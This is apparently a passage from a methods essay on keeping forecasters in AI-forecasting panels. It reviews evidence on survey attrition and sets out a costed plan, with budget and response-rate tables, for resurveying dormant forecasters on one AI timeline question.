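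Outdated contact details could be a problem for AI panels too, because a researcher who changes employer may lose their work email address. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, distinguishes between failing to locate someone, failing to get through to them and failing to persuade them. A larger payment helps only with persuasion. In an American study of older people, members who had named a friend or relative as a backup contact in 2016 had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in the next wave than members who had not. They may have been more committed to the study already, so the backup contacts may not have caused the whole difference.

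Organisers can also ask members whether they expect to continue. *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel* (Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues, 2022) modelled responses from 3,366 members of an American survey panel. It estimated a 20% response rate for people who said they were extremely likely to take part in future surveys, and 4% for those who said they were "somewhat" or "not at all" likely to. Organisers could use such answers to approach likely leavers before they go.

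The evidence on payments is weaker. Bonuses in the American election poll were not assigned at random, so nobody can tell how many people stayed because of them. The poll's results also suggest that paying only reluctant members can change the mix of people who stay. An organiser who tries this on an AI panel should check whether members with early and late timelines leave at different rates once the payments start.

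### A costed procedure for one AI question

An organiser could test the aggregate forecast on the question with 1,800 forecasters for about €7,600. The cost per contact attempt comes from the French experiment, while the payments and daily rates are assumptions.

1. Define the target crowd as everyone who has forecast on the question. Count people as active if they have entered or reaffirmed a forecast in the past year.
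2. Choose 160 of the 1,600 dormant forecasters and 50 of the 200 active ones at random.
3. Offer all 210 people €25 for a 15-minute survey, and try each person up to five times over three weeks.
4. Show a random half of the dormant forecasters their old forecast before they answer, and don't show anyone the current aggregate.
5. Publish the estimate for the whole crowd with the range that allows for any answer from the people who stayed silent.

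| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing records and choosing the samples | 3 days at €300 | €900 |
| Contacting people | Up to 1,050 attempts at about €1 | €1,050 |
| Payments | 120 dormant and 45 active people at €25 | €4,125 |
| Analysis | 5 days at €300 | €1,500 |
| Total | | €7,575 |

The budget is based on a 75% response rate from the dormant sample, which would be unusually high. The French panel got answers from 44% of people who had missed two surveys, even with phone calls, and Zhang and colleagues got answers from 24% after about three years. If respondents average 30% in each case, the range depends heavily on the response rate.

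| Answers from the 160 | Response rate | Possible mean for all 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 75% | 25% to 47% |
| 70 | 44% | 17% to 67% |
| 38 | 24% | 11% to 79% |

With 70 answers or fewer to a question about dates, the organiser could not put any bound on the median. If replies come in slowly, the organiser should therefore spend more on the same 160 people before inviting anyone else. Doubling everyone's payment to €50 would raise the total to about €11,700.

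The answers would allow the organiser to check for several different failures.

| Possible failure | How the organiser would detect it |
|---|---|
| Active forecasters don't represent the original crowd | Dormant forecasters' new answers differ from active forecasters' current ones |
| Dormant forecasts are out of date | The same people's new answers differ from their old forecasts |
| Reweighting doesn't remove the bias | Leavers' new answers differ from those of active people who once made similar forecasts |
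| The survey itself changes answers | Active people answer differently in the survey and on the site |
| Old forecasts influence new ones | People who saw their old forecast first stay closer to it |

With 120 answers, the margin of error on the dormant forecasters' average would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the organiser could easily detect a 15-point gap between them and the active group. The test of whether old forecasts influence new ones compares two groups of only 60 people each, and would probably miss an effect smaller than about 9 points.
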